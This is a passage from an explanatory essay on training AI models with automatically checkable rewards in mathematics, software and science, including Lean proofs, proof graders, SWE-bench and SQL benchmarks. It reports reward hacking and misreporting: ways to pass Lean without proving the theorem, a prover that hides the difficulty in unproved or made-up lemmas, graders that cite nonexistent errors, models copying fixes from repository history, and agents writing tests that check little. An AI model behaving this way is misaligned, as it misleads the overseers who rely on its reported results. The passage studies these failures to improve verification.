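This gives the model a signal at every word instead of one score at the end, and nobody has to build a check for the outcome or process the same invoice a thousand times. However, if the informed copy misunderstands the correction, the other copy learns the misunderstanding. Patel also notes that once the copy without the record makes a mistake, the rest of its attempt follows from that mistake, and the informed copy's predictions no longer help much. He suggests having the informed copy rewrite the attempt from that point on.

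Patel's more speculative proposal is "dreaming", in which the model builds a simulation of its workplace and practises there. A system called EfficientZero did something similar with Atari games. After two hours of play on an unfamiliar game, it would probably beat a human beginner with the same practice, because it played out dozens of simulated moves for every real one. Patel admits that the world is much harder to simulate than a game.

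Some products already learn from use in a more limited way. The code editor Cursor updates its autocomplete model from more than 400 million requests a day, based on which suggestions programmers accept. But every request trains the same skill, so the model doesn't learn how a particular company works. In September 2026, OpenAI let GPT-6 Astra keep notes during long coding jobs and search its earlier work. The notes preserve details without changing the model's weights. Patel doubts that notes are enough to build a skill, and compares them to teaching the saxophone by having each beginner play once and leave written advice for the next.

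Researchers might also use AI to find a better learning method. In December 2025, Patel thought it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that had defeated people for decades, but by November 2026 he expected superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still says that models lack basic learning abilities and that GPT-6 can't do his video editor's job. But he now argues that AI research has many measures that a machine can check, including how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen. If so, developers can test new learning methods cheaply and as often as they like, even though much of the work they want the models to learn can't be repeated that way. Reed doubts that this would be enough, because researchers would need a varied set of real problems to tell which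 method learns best outside the games.

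## Mathematics: formal proofs and graded written proofs

Mathematics is one of the easiest kinds of work for a model to practise, because an attempt needs no laboratory, website or customer, and the model can start again freely. Progress therefore depends mostly on checking the work. Developers can compare a final answer with a key, have a program check a formal proof, or train a model to grade a proof written in ordinary language.

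Checking a final answer against an answer key doesn't check the reasoning behind it. A model that simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is right, but the same method would wrongly turn 13/34 into 1/4. Many problems also ask for a proof, so they have no final answer to check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers still frequently write invalid proofs, and often judge a wrong proof to be valid even when its flaws are obvious.

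| Reward | What each problem needs | What it can reward | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the final answer | The right answer | A correct number or formula | Whether the reasoning holds |
| Acceptance by Lean | The statement in Lean's language | A complete formal proof | Partial progress, and sound proofs that nobody has formalised |
| A trained grader's score | Only the problem itself | Any written proof, complete or partial | Errors that the grader overlooks |

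### What Lean checks

Lean is a proof assistant, software that mechanically checks whether every step of a proof follows. The user writes the statement in Lean's formal language and builds the proof from tactics, small programs that each carry out a step. To prove that the square of an even number is even, one tactic might introduce an even number n, another write it as 2k, and a third rewrite n² as 2 × 2k². After each tactic, Lean displays what remains to be proved. Together the tactics produce a full record of the argument, and Lean's core program, the kernel, checks that record. The user can write "sorry" in place of a missing step and carry on, but a proof containing "sorry" doesn't count as finished.

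A model rewarded when Lean accepts its proof may learn to pass without proving the intended theorem. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) lists several ways a submission could do this. It could prove a similar theorem instead, redefine a term so that the theorem becomes trivial, assume the result as a new axiom, or switch off the kernel's check. The paper's checker compiles each submission in isolation, requires the statement and every definition behind it to match a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again. A submission could then be wrongly accepted only through a bug in the kernel, the checker or the isolation.

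False rejections are a bigger problem. A correct argument may rely on standard results that are missing from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and the model then has to prove those as well. Translating even a finished research proof into Lean takes a lot of work. The system in *LeanMarathon* (2026) formalised seven theorems from two papers on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, in three groups that took about 4,000, 8,500 and 14,600 lines of Lean.

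### How AlphaProof learned

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to write Lean proofs through reinforcement learning. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, first trained a network on code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 steps from human-written Mathlib proofs. The reinforcement learning stage then required far more formalised problems than people had produced.

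The researchers therefore adapted a Gemini language model to translate problems into Lean. It turned about one million problems into about 80 million formal statements, with several versions of each problem. In a test on 50 olympiad problems, it translated 60% correctly overall, 81% in algebra and 33% in combinatorics. Wrong translations did little harm in training because each was still a definite mathematical statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove, and Lean could check the result. The translation took about 100,000 chip-days, compared with 80,000 for the main RL stage.

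During that stage, a program repeatedly picked a statement and randomly assigned AlphaProof either to prove or disprove it. The program prioritised statements that were new or that AlphaProof solved only some of the time, and spent less effort on those AlphaProof always or never solved. It also allowed a longer search after each failure.

In each search, the network took what remained to be proved as input, suggested tactics and estimated how many more steps the proof would take. The search program tried the tactics in Lean and continued from the most promising results. If a tactic split the problem into parts that needed five and three more steps, the remaining length counted as five, not eight. This encouraged the network to split problems into parts of similar difficulty. The network trained on the tactics that worked in successful searches and learned nothing from failed ones, whereas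 GRPO also uses failed attempts to adjust the model.

When AlphaProof didn't solve a problem by search, a language model wrote hundreds of thousands of variants of it, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. AlphaProof then trained on these along with the original. A model can't learn from a task it never solves, but by solving an easier variant it can learn something the original requires. On past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), excluding geometry, AlphaProof solved 44% with 12 chip-hours of search per problem and 58% after training on variants. The second result took about 1,000 times as much computing, so the variants may not account for all of the improvement.

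Experts translated the five non-geometry problems from the 2024 IMO into Lean by hand. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, another model generated hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof then proved three of the five problems, each after two to three days of training on variants. Only five human contestants had solved the hardest of the three. A separate system solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

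### From a specialised prover to general models

By 2026, general language models could do much of this work without a specialised prover. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro edits a Lean file, reads the error messages and tries again. The full version can pass parts of a proof to AlphaProof. It also keeps a collection of unfinished proofs. Lean does not score unfinished proofs, so another model ranks them by plausibility, clarity and novelty.

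AlphaProof Nexus proved 9 of 353 formal statements taken from open Erdős problems, for a few hundred dollars per problem. A basic version without AlphaProof or the ranking later proved the same nine, though it cost more on the hardest ones.

In failed attempts, the system often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the problem in slightly different words, even when instructed not to. It also relied on lemmas that it described as established results but had made up. A reader might miss either flaw in a long written proof, but in Lean both leave an unproved step marked "sorry".

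*OEIS OPEN* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested general models with simple tools on 492 open conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. AlphaProof Nexus had already proved 44 of them. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 with a limit of $50 per conjecture, and its successful attempts cost about $10 on average. If each of the 345 failures used its full $50, the total cost per settled conjecture was about $127. Claude Fable 5 settled 44% of a random subset of 100 with a $200 limit. Most of these conjectures had probably received little attention before.

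*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) used a similarly simple loop. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the loop proved all six problems from the 2026 IMO for about $8 each, but it settled only 8 of 236 open research statements.

Adamczewski and Bloom set a harder test. Bloom, who runs the main online catalogue of Erdős problems, chose the 68 open conjectures he considered most difficult and interesting. With one attempt at each conjecture and a limit of $300 per attempt, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom used that success rate to estimate an expected cost of roughly $10,000 per solution.

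| Problems | System | Solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2026 | h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 6 | About $8 per problem |
| Putnam undergraduate competition, past years | h1 with GPT-5.5 | 670 of 672, and the last two with extra attempts | About $18 per problem |
| Integer sequence conjectures | Claude Opus 4.8 | 147 of 492 | Up to $50 per conjecture |
| Open Erdős statements | AlphaProof Nexus | 9 of 353 | A few hundred dollars per problem |
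| Selected hard Erdős conjectures | GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 68 | Up to $300 per conjecture |

Every row uses the same kind of check, so differences in checkability can't explain why the success rate falls from 100% to 3%. Ranking mathematical tasks by checkability alone would therefore miss most of what matters.

Further attempts by GPT-6 Astra, some with larger budgets, brought its total to five of the 68 conjectures. All its attempts together cost more than $220,000. It solved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four, while all 172 completed attempts at 56 others failed. Repetition helped with a few problems, including two that the model solved in only one attempt out of three.

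### Training a grader for written proofs

A grader of written proofs can reward work that nobody has formalized in Lean. To train one, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 proof problems from contests and had a model write solutions. Mathematicians scored a sample of these solutions, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with small errors or omitted details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error.

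The grader reads a problem and a proof, lists any errors it finds and gives the proof a score. It has no reference solution to compare the proof with. In training, its reward is 1 minus the difference between its score and an expert's, so if it gives 0.5 to a proof that the expert scored 0, the reward is 0.5. The reward is 0 if it leaves out the list or the score.

This reward has a serious fault, because it depends on the score but not on the reasons for it. Suppose an expert gave a proof 0 because it divides by zero in line 4. The grader can get the full reward by giving 0 and describing a nonexistent error in line 9. A model trying to repair the proof would then change the wrong line.

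To fix this, the researchers trained a second grader on experts' ratings of the first grader's reports. The second grader checks whether the errors listed in a report exist and justify the score. It then gives the report a rating between 0 and 1, which multiplies the first grader's reward, so a report rated 0 gets no reward even if its score is right. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate. But these ratings came from the second grader, and the first grader was trained to raise them, so some of the gain could be reward hacking.

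The model that writes proofs has to grade its own work too. Before this training, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the grader could easily find flaws. Its reward is

R = 0.76 × P + 0.24 × (1 − |S − P|) × Q

where P is the grader's score for the proof, S is the score the model gives itself, and Q is the second grader's rating of the model's report on its own proof. The reward is 0 if the response doesn't follow the required format.

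| Grader's score (P) | Model's own score (S) | Rating of its report (Q) | Reward (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | Any | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | Any | 0 |

A model that can't solve a problem still scores 0.24 if it correctly explains why its proof fails. When every proof in a group is wrong, Lean would score them all 0, but this grading scheme gives higher scores to attempts where the model acknowledges its errors, so training can at least make it better at recognising a bad proof.

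As the model improved, its mistakes became subtler and experts needed longer to find them, so the researchers automated the labelling of new proofs. The first grader examined each proof several times. Whenever it reported an error, the second grader checked the report several times, and the report counted as valid if most of the checks confirmed it. If enough valid reports agreed on the lowest score, the proof got that score. If there were no valid reports of an error, it got 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to an expert. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling completely, and spot checks found that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

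Confirming a reported error in a proof is easier than finding one, as with flaws in software. But a label of 1 means only that repeated searches found no errors.

For the hardest contest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, then revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds or until one passed all 64 checks. Human experts graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO, a gold-medal performance, and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

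### How often graders make mistakes

A proof can pass all 64 examinations and still contain an error, because the grader may miss the same error every time. If its mistakes were independent, even a 90% chance of missing an error in each examination would leave only about a 0.1% chance of missing it in all 64.

Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, found signs that different models tend to make mistakes on the same proofs. They tested graders on 200 written proofs, half of them correct. The grader had to label every step, counting the first error and everything after it as incorrect, which is a stricter test than deciding whether a proof is right overall. Four leading models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled 72% to 80% of the proofs without a mistake. All four went wrong on the same 26 proofs. If they made mistakes independently at these rates, we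 would expect all four to fail on fewer than one proof.

Some of those 26 labels may be wrong, because they came from Lean rather than from people. A model wrote each step in both prose and Lean, without seeing any feedback. Lean found the first step that failed, and another model tried to screen out failures caused only by formal syntax. Before the final clean-up, a third model audited 30 flagged steps from each of the two largest classes of mathematical error and judged 13 in each class to be sound.

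Training on labels of this kind still raised a small grader's score on the test from 48% to 75%. The same amount of training on a well-known set of human labels raised it to 60%, though the human labels gave the better result on one of four outside tests. Lean can therefore help train a grader that works only from ordinary language.

Another option is to translate a written proof into Lean and check it there. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 137 proofs by students in a university linear algebra course. The system very rarely passed a faulty or incomplete proof. But of the 56 fully correct proofs, it marked 11 as containing an error and four as incomplete, a false rejection rate of 27%. The researchers chose faster, weaker models so that students wouldn't have to wait, and these sometimes failed to prove valid steps that departed from the expected solutions.

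The translation could also hide mistakes. It changed the meaning of 22 of 117 wrong steps, but only 18 of 1,038 correct ones. In a typical case, a student forgot to transpose a matrix, which left two matrices that can't be multiplied. Lean couldn't process the statement, so the translating model silently corrected it, and Lean then checked a step the student hadn't written.

### Does the formal statement match the question?

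Translating a research problem into a formal statement carries the same risk, because Lean checks a proof only against that statement. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 formal statements. Contributors had already corrected 291 translation mistakes in the collection. An audit of 100 statements found 14 that didn't match their sources. Seven differed slightly but were at least as hard as intended, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended.

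The answer to Erdős problem 741 depends on what "density" means. Let A be a set of whole numbers, and let A + A be the set of all sums of two numbers from A. The first part of the problem is roughly whether, when A + A has positive density, A can always be split into two parts whose own sets of sums both have positive density.

The natural density of a set of whole numbers is the value that the set's share of the numbers up to N approaches as N grows. Some sets have no natural density because the share never approaches a single value. For example, numbers with an odd number of digits make up 9% of the numbers up to 99 and 91% of those up to 999, and the share keeps swinging between these levels. The upper density of this set is the highest level to which the share keeps returning, about 91%, and its lower density is the lowest, about 9%.

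AlphaProof Nexus showed that the answer to the problem is no if "density" means natural density and yes if it means upper density. Nobody yet knows the answer for lower density. Lean accepted both proofs, and both are correct, but Lean couldn't determine which kind of density the problem should specify. The catalogue's wording now specifies upper density.

Such questions affect the count of the system's successes. Adamczewski and Bloom think its nine proofs unambiguously settled four Erdős problems. The rest settled parts or variants of problems, or depended on how one reads the question.

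Sometimes a faulty formal statement does no damage. The formal version of Erdős problem 124 included an unintended assumption. The mathematician Boris Alexeev had an AI system called Aristotle prove it, and the proof happened not to use that assumption, so it still answered the original question. In other cases the fault is obvious from the result. The h1 system found a short disproof of a formal version of the Poincaré conjecture, and that version turned out to lack a necessary condition.

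Faulty statements are especially common among the statements that AI settles, because many faulty statements are easier than the intended problem. If 3 statements in 100 were trivial by mistake, and a system proved those 3 and 3 of the other 97, half of its accepted proofs would not answer the intended question. According to *Formal Conjectures*, inspecting the proofs and disproofs that automated provers find across the collection mostly reveals faulty statements.

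Several precautions help ensure that a formal statement captures the intended problem. Before AlphaProof Nexus could attempt a conjecture about a sequence, it had to prove that the formal definition produced the right first few terms. People can also write and review the statement before anyone has a proof. Formal proofs of two major results of 2026, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra and a solution to the Hopf problem in geometry, matched statements already in the collection. But sometimes only the person who posed a problem can settle what it means. AlphaProof Nexus solved a version of a problem by the mathematician Ben Green for real-valued functions, and Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. People found a likely counterexample to the intended version by numerical experiment, and the system proved that it worked.

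### How people accept AI proofs

The major results of 2026 have been checked in different ways. On 4 December, OpenAI published a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous question about the shapes of four-dimensional spaces. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that Lean has checked the main result.

Nine outside mathematicians verified OpenAI's earlier disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). The conjecture concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

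Expert checking takes a lot of people. In the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI on unpublished research problems, 30 referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees on each. They could ask for revisions and judge a proof's originality, clarity and citations, none of which Lean checks. But they would have to repeat the work for every new AI system.

Scott Aaronson reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that Lean has certified an AI-generated proof of the conjecture, a long-open question about the limits of quantum computers, and that human experts have gone through the proof and understood it.

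A proof can be checked well before people understand it. One of GPT-6 Astra's extra solutions disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1931. Lean confirmed the proof, but Bloom had to rework it in different mathematical terms to find what he considered a more natural explanation. He and Adamczewski describe his notes on the five solutions as placeholders until experts write full papers. Deciding whether two accepted proofs contain the same idea also takes judgment. On a first look, Bloom and Adamczewski thought that six disproofs of one conjecture contained three distinct arguments.

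Lean can check that a step follows from an earlier theorem, but not whether the paper credits the people who proved that theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. But *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports the committee's complaint that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier human work the proof relies on.

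## Software: what tests check and what they miss

Few programs have a proof that they work, but many have tests. A test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with what the programmer expects.

### Turning a repository into tasks

A software project keeps its code and a history of every change in a repository. A typical change begins when someone reports a bug in a short text called an issue. A developer submits a fix, often with new tests, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the code.

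SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, turns past code fixes into tasks, and the same method produces training environments. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes the tasks. The model gets the issue text and the code as it stood before the fix. Two sets of tests, which the model doesn't see, then grade its change. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests already passed on the old code and must keep passing. The model solves the task only if every test passes.

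Suppose a shop promises free delivery on orders of $50 or more, but its program charges for delivery on an order of exactly $50. A fail-to-pass test would place a $50 order and check that delivery is free. Pass-to-pass tests would place orders of $49 and $51, which the program already handles correctly. If a model made all delivery free, the program would pass the $50 test but fail the $49 test.

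The environment also has to keep the model from finding the human fix. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, describes running each attempt in an isolated container with no network access, after deleting the part of the project's history that contains the solution.

Programming became the first large commercial field for RLVR partly because programmers had already built checks for their own use. *Research Update* (August 2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, points out that tests are reusable, run quickly and need no human reviewer. Open-source projects publish their code and past fixes, so a script can collect tasks from them. Answers to contest mathematics problems are also easy to check, but few customers pay for them, whereas many companies pay for code. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) reports that 76% of respondents to a 2024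 survey by the programming site Stack Overflow used or planned to use AI tools.

However, this method only produces tasks from work that someone has already finished and tested. Of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset that experts screened for fairness, 87% are bug fixes, and none involve deciding what a new system should do. The screeners estimated that an experienced engineer could finish about nine in ten of the tasks within an hour each. Almost half of the tasks come from one web framework, Django.

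### What a passing change can get wrong

A test suite covers only the behaviour that someone thought to test, and speed is often left out. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that only one in nine changes in which AI agents tried to make software faster included a performance test. In a pilot, an agent re-ran some of the changes that projects had rejected. The claimed improvement appeared in a quarter of them and failed to appear in more than half, though mostly on workloads that the agent had constructed itself.

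Coding agents now write many tests as well as the code, and a test can run without checking much. For example, a test that calls a function but doesn't compare the result with anything will pass almost regardless of what the function returns. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik (2026) classified 86,156 changes that five coding agents made to test files and found that 80.2% contained weak explicit checks or none. Banik classified the changes by the form of the code, so the study could have missed checks in other files.

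Tests also provide little evidence of whether other programmers can read a change, whether it suits the project, or how easy it will be to alter later. In an example from *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 had to create one function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings several lines long, it sent only the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly to the error stream. The output is currently the same either way, but if a maintainer later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning will end up there.

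Security is even harder to test, because an attacker looks for inputs that the programmer didn't consider. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* cites earlier studies that found frequent vulnerabilities in AI-generated code. Maintenance problems may take months to appear, which is too late for a training reward. Even then, according to the same paper's subtitle, measurement choices determine the conclusion about how well agents' code survives.

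### Would the maintainers accept it?

In March 2026, METR published a study of how much these omissions matter. Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 issues. Of the changes, 265 had passed the tests. The changes came from five models, of which the oldest was a mid-2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each change or ask for more work, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

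The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. METR used this as a baseline and expressed each model's acceptance rate as a share of it. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's attempts, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. The adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automatic score, compared with 34.9 points before the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

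Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the bug or broke other code, so they should have failed the tests. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards, problems the tests weren't designed to detect. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the share of changes that maintainers accepted barely rose, but many attempts moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality.

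The gap between the automatic score and maintainers' decisions can make a large difference to forecasts. METR also estimated the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a person. The Decoder reports that for Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was about 50 minutes based on the automatic score and about eight minutes based on maintainers' decisions. METR considers these estimates less stable because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length.

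METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what AI can do. The agents had one try, while human developers usually revise their work after a review, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. Maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the old human fixes, but METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The gap seemed to widen by 9.6 points a year, but this trend mostly disappears when the comparison includes only the best model of each period.

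METR's August 2025 study was smaller and used harder tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. Claude passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers read 15 of its changes and judged none ready to merge, including four that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had faulty documentation, three had formatting problems, and one got the central function wrong. The researchers estimated that fixing each one would take a person 26 minutes on average. That would still save time if reading Claude's code and finding its faults didn't take too long.

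Agents have improved a great deal since the maintainer study, but METR's list of shorter studies, *Notes*, included no repeat of it as of mid-November 2026. The closest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 projects wrote its tasks and the criteria for accepting a solution. A solution scores zero if it fails any mandatory criterion, and otherwise earns points for the criteria it meets. In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% across all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest.

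Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that by October, Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on a new version with larger tasks, while GPT-6 Astra had scored 53.3% and 42.8%. Cognition also reports that models still struggle to infer what the user wants and to respect unstated constraints. The scores don't show whether the gap METR reported has narrowed, because they come without a tests-only score for the same solutions. Cognition also keeps the tasks private, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels version 1.1 "Not enough info".

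Setting up checks for all this takes a long time. Each FrontierCode task took a maintainer more than 40 hours, so 150 tasks took more than 6,000 hours.

Maintainers' decisions aren't a perfect measure of quality either. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined why projects had turned down 306 fixes by AI agents. The most common reason was that the fix was no longer relevant, for instance because another change had already dealt with the issue. Training a model to avoid such rejections might teach it little about writing code.

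### Tests that reject good work

METR mostly examined changes that had passed. OpenAI, which created SWE-bench Verified, examined tasks that models often failed and found the opposite error, in which tests reject correct solutions. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 82 tasks, which is 59.4% of those audited and 16% of the whole benchmark. Brand and Denain had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty.

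In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required a specific implementation detail. One issue was a request for a diagram tool to read the type hints in Python code. The human fix added a function called "get_annotation", and the tests import that function by name, so a solution that does the same job under another name fails before the tests check its behavior. In another 26, the tests covered features that the issue didn't mention. One human fix had resolved three issues about a mathematical function, and the tests checked all three, but the task described only one.

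METR's maintainers found fewer false rejections. They reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected change for only one issue. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's findings, because OpenAI's reviewers asked whether the tests could reject a working solution, while METR's asked whether a particular rejected solution was good enough to merge.

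Tests that require details missing from the task description can reward memory. The tests for one Django task require a parameter called "edit_only", which the description doesn't clearly ask for. While solving it, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the task text for at least some tasks. If a model remembers or guesses the right name in some training attempts, the reward reinforces that answer.

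OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks. AI investigators supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

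If roughly 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved all the sound tasks and none of the broken ones would score about 70%, so a score of 80.3% must include some broken tasks. Some tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix passes. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. Models can also cheat. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

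Both benchmarks have these faults because they reuse developers' tests. A developer who writes a test alongside a fix wants to confirm that this fix works, and has no reason to allow for every other way of fixing the bug.

### Two queries with the same result

Database queries, which analysts write in SQL to answer business questions, seem even simpler to check. A program can run a model's query on an example database and compare the rows it returns with those from an expert's reference query.

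But two queries can return the same rows and mean different things. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026) describes a case where the reference query averaged a customer's order totals, while the model's query averaged the prices of individual items. The answers matched because the customer in the example database had only ordered one item at a time. The amounts below are made up to show the difference.

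| Customer's two orders | Average order total | Average item price |
|---|---|---|
| One item at $20, and one at $40 | $30 | $30 |
| Two items at $10 and $20, and one at $60 | $45 | $30 |

The researchers looked for such coincidences with VeriEQL, a program that checks whether two queries agree on every database up to a limited size. It found a disagreement for 32.8% of the queries that had earned a reward in a pilot training run, and this rate didn't fall as the model improved.

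The reference queries were often wrong too. SQL experts checked about 2,500 training examples from the popular BIRD dataset, and a second expert reviewed every correction. They found errors in 61% of the examples and corrected 52.1% of the reference queries. One question asked about tweets with over 1,000 likes, but its reference query looked for more than 10. A language model that searched for errors before the experts did was usually right when it reported one, but it found only about a quarter of them.

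The researchers then changed the reward. A query still gets 0 if it returns the wrong rows. If it returns the right rows, it gets 1, or 0.8 if VeriEQL refutes it. The deduction is small because VeriEQL can't handle every query. Even so, when all the attempts in a group return the right rows, the model can now learn to prefer the ones that VeriEQL hasn't refuted. The model also loses 0.1 if it skips a required step, such as checking its query against the notes that come with a question. One note defined "sodium-free" as zero sodium, but the model's query had used less than 5.

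The table gives the accuracy of the open model Kimi-K2.6 with one answer per question, calculated from the gains that Zhu and Choi report. Experts had corrected only the reference queries in the first test, but had also corrected the questions and notes in the second.

| Training | Queries corrected | Everything corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Original data, new reward | 74.4% | 80.0% |
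| Repaired data, ordinary reward | 88.6% | 90.0% |
| Repaired data, new reward | 91.4% | 93.8% |

Training on the uncorrected data made the model worse, even though there was almost four times as much of it. Plesner and colleagues had found that training tolerates random errors fairly well, but these errors followed patterns that the model could learn. For example, many reference queries failed to remove duplicates, and a model trained on the uncorrected data removed them correctly in only 5 of the 30 problems that required it.

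When the finished model wrote 16 queries per question and chose from the largest group with matching results, it reached 93.0% on the first test. People score 92.96%, but on BIRD's own test questions, so the comparison is approximate. *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost at $0.56 per question and reports that the model beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra at 12% to 15% of their cost. This summary was published in August 2026 by the AI company Thinking Machines, whose training service the researchers used. The experts' work on 2,500 examples therefore produced a large improvement, but in a single skill.

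### What a proof could add

VeriEQL is a limited form of formal verification, which uses mathematical reasoning to show that a program behaves as required. Tests try only some inputs, but a full proof covers all of them, such as every list a sorting program could receive. A proof assistant such as Lean can check the proof automatically, so a developer could use that check as a training reward that rejects any program that fails on an input the tests missed.

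To prove a program correct, someone still has to write the specification, the formal statement of what the program must do. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. A model in training might well find that solution, since it is much easier than sorting. The specification also has to require that the output contain exactly the items in the input. Even then, the proof wouldn't show that the code is readable, or that it is fast enough unless the specification limits its running time.

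Business software is harder to specify because the rules are often unclear. The shop with free delivery from $50 has to decide whether an order still qualifies when a voucher brings it down to $45. A proof can show that the program follows a given rule, but not which rule the shop wants.

In the SQL study, the reference query served as the specification. Where that query was wrong, a proof that the model's query was equivalent would only have shown that both made the same mistake. Some questions were still ambiguous after the reference queries were corrected. Zhu and Choi found that in 69% of the finished model's remaining failures, it had given a valid answer to an ambiguous question but had read the question differently from the reference query.

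## Science and research: when an experiment has to decide

A program can check a formal proof or run a test suite by itself, because everything it needs is already on the computer. Much of science can't be checked this way. If a model proposes a new antibiotic, someone has to grow bacteria and add the compound. If it works against the bacteria, someone eventually has to test it in patients. How well a scientific task suits RLVR depends largely on what it takes to find out whether a result is right.

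### From a calculation to a clinical trial

The table orders scientific questions by what decides them, starting with the cheapest. The figures are rough, and the first row is only illustrative.

| What decides | Example | Time for one result | Cost of one result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Does a published analysis give the same answer when someone runs it again? | Minutes | Cents |
| Simulation | How much energy does a molecule have in a given shape? | About 60 processor-hours | A few dollars |
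| Laboratory assay | Does a compound stop bacteria from growing? | Hours to days | Hundreds to thousands of dollars |
| Clinical trial | Does a drug help patients? | Years | About $19 million |

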